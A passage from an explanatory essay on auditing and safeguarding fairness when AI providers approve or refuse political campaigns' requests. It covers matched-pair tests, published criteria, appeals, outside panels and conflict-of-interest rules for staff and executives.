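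Suppose the auditor sends 200 pairs, and the provider treats both versions the same way in 180 of them but approves one version and refuses the other in the remaining 20. If party made no difference, each of those 20 would be like a coin toss. If 17 of them went against the same party, chance would be a poor explanation, because 20 coin tosses come out at least that lopsided only about once in 400 tries. The auditor can then read the 20 split decisions and ask the reviewers to explain them.

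A comparison of Democrats with Republicans would have missed any unfairness to Bores, since his main rival was also a Democrat. Auditors should therefore also send pairs of requests that keep the party the same but change the candidate's position on AI regulation. When software makes the decision, they need to repeat each pair several times, because a chatbot may treat identical requests differently.

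Matched tests have limits too. Real opponents differ, so an ad about one candidate's criminal conviction may have no honest equivalent for the other. Outsiders would also struggle to run the tests without the provider's help, because an invented campaign has no genuine registration number. The tests only show whether staff apply the rule evenly, so they don't help a party that the rule itself puts at a disadvantage.

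### Safeguards and where they fall short

Published criteria are the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the others depend on them. A campaign can follow and an auditor can test a rule such as "We refuse realistic video of an opponent doing something that never happened." A rule about the provider's reputation would let reviewers' own politics affect decisions, as happened at the banks. Very detailed criteria help cheats word their requests to fit, so a provider may need to publish its rules but keep its detection methods private.

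When a provider refuses a campaign, it should say which rule it applied and what it based the decision on. AI providers mostly aren't bound by the secrecy rules that can stop banks from explaining their refusals. It would be foolish to tell a network of fake accounts how the provider caught it, but a registered candidate who has given a name and phone number should get an explanation.

Appeals have to be fast to be useful. A provider could promise a decision by a second person within 24 hours during the last month of a campaign, and within a few hours in the last three days. Because that person works for the same company, an appeal is better at correcting an individual's mistake than a conflict of interest among executives. An outside panel would be more convincing to a candidate whom the executives are spending money to defeat. Retired election officials from different parties could sit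 on it, along with someone to represent independents and small parties.

An outside auditor can look at refusals, approvals, waiting times and the results of matched tests. The provider will usually pick and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Publishing the counts by party and type of request would let critics do their own analysis. But a useful audit needs a few hundred decisions, and most of them come shortly before the election, so the results would come too late to help the losing candidate.

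Staff who decide campaign cases shouldn't lobby, advise candidates or report to anyone who does. Executives who fund a race shouldn't be able to see or overrule decisions about the campaigns in it. A provider can also hide the party's name from reviewers when the request makes sense without it. It probably can't forbid its staff to donate, since California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, bars employers from controlling employees' political activities. But it can keep anyone who has donated to a candidate off that candidate's case. Larger federal donations are public, so outsiders could check.

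None of this stops a reviewer from knowing which side the company's president is on. A small provider may also have only one person to write the rules, decide the cases and hear the appeals. Providers can reduce both problems by requiring approval for very few uses, because a candidate who can draft speeches and translate leaflets without approval has less to fear from a hostile reviewer.
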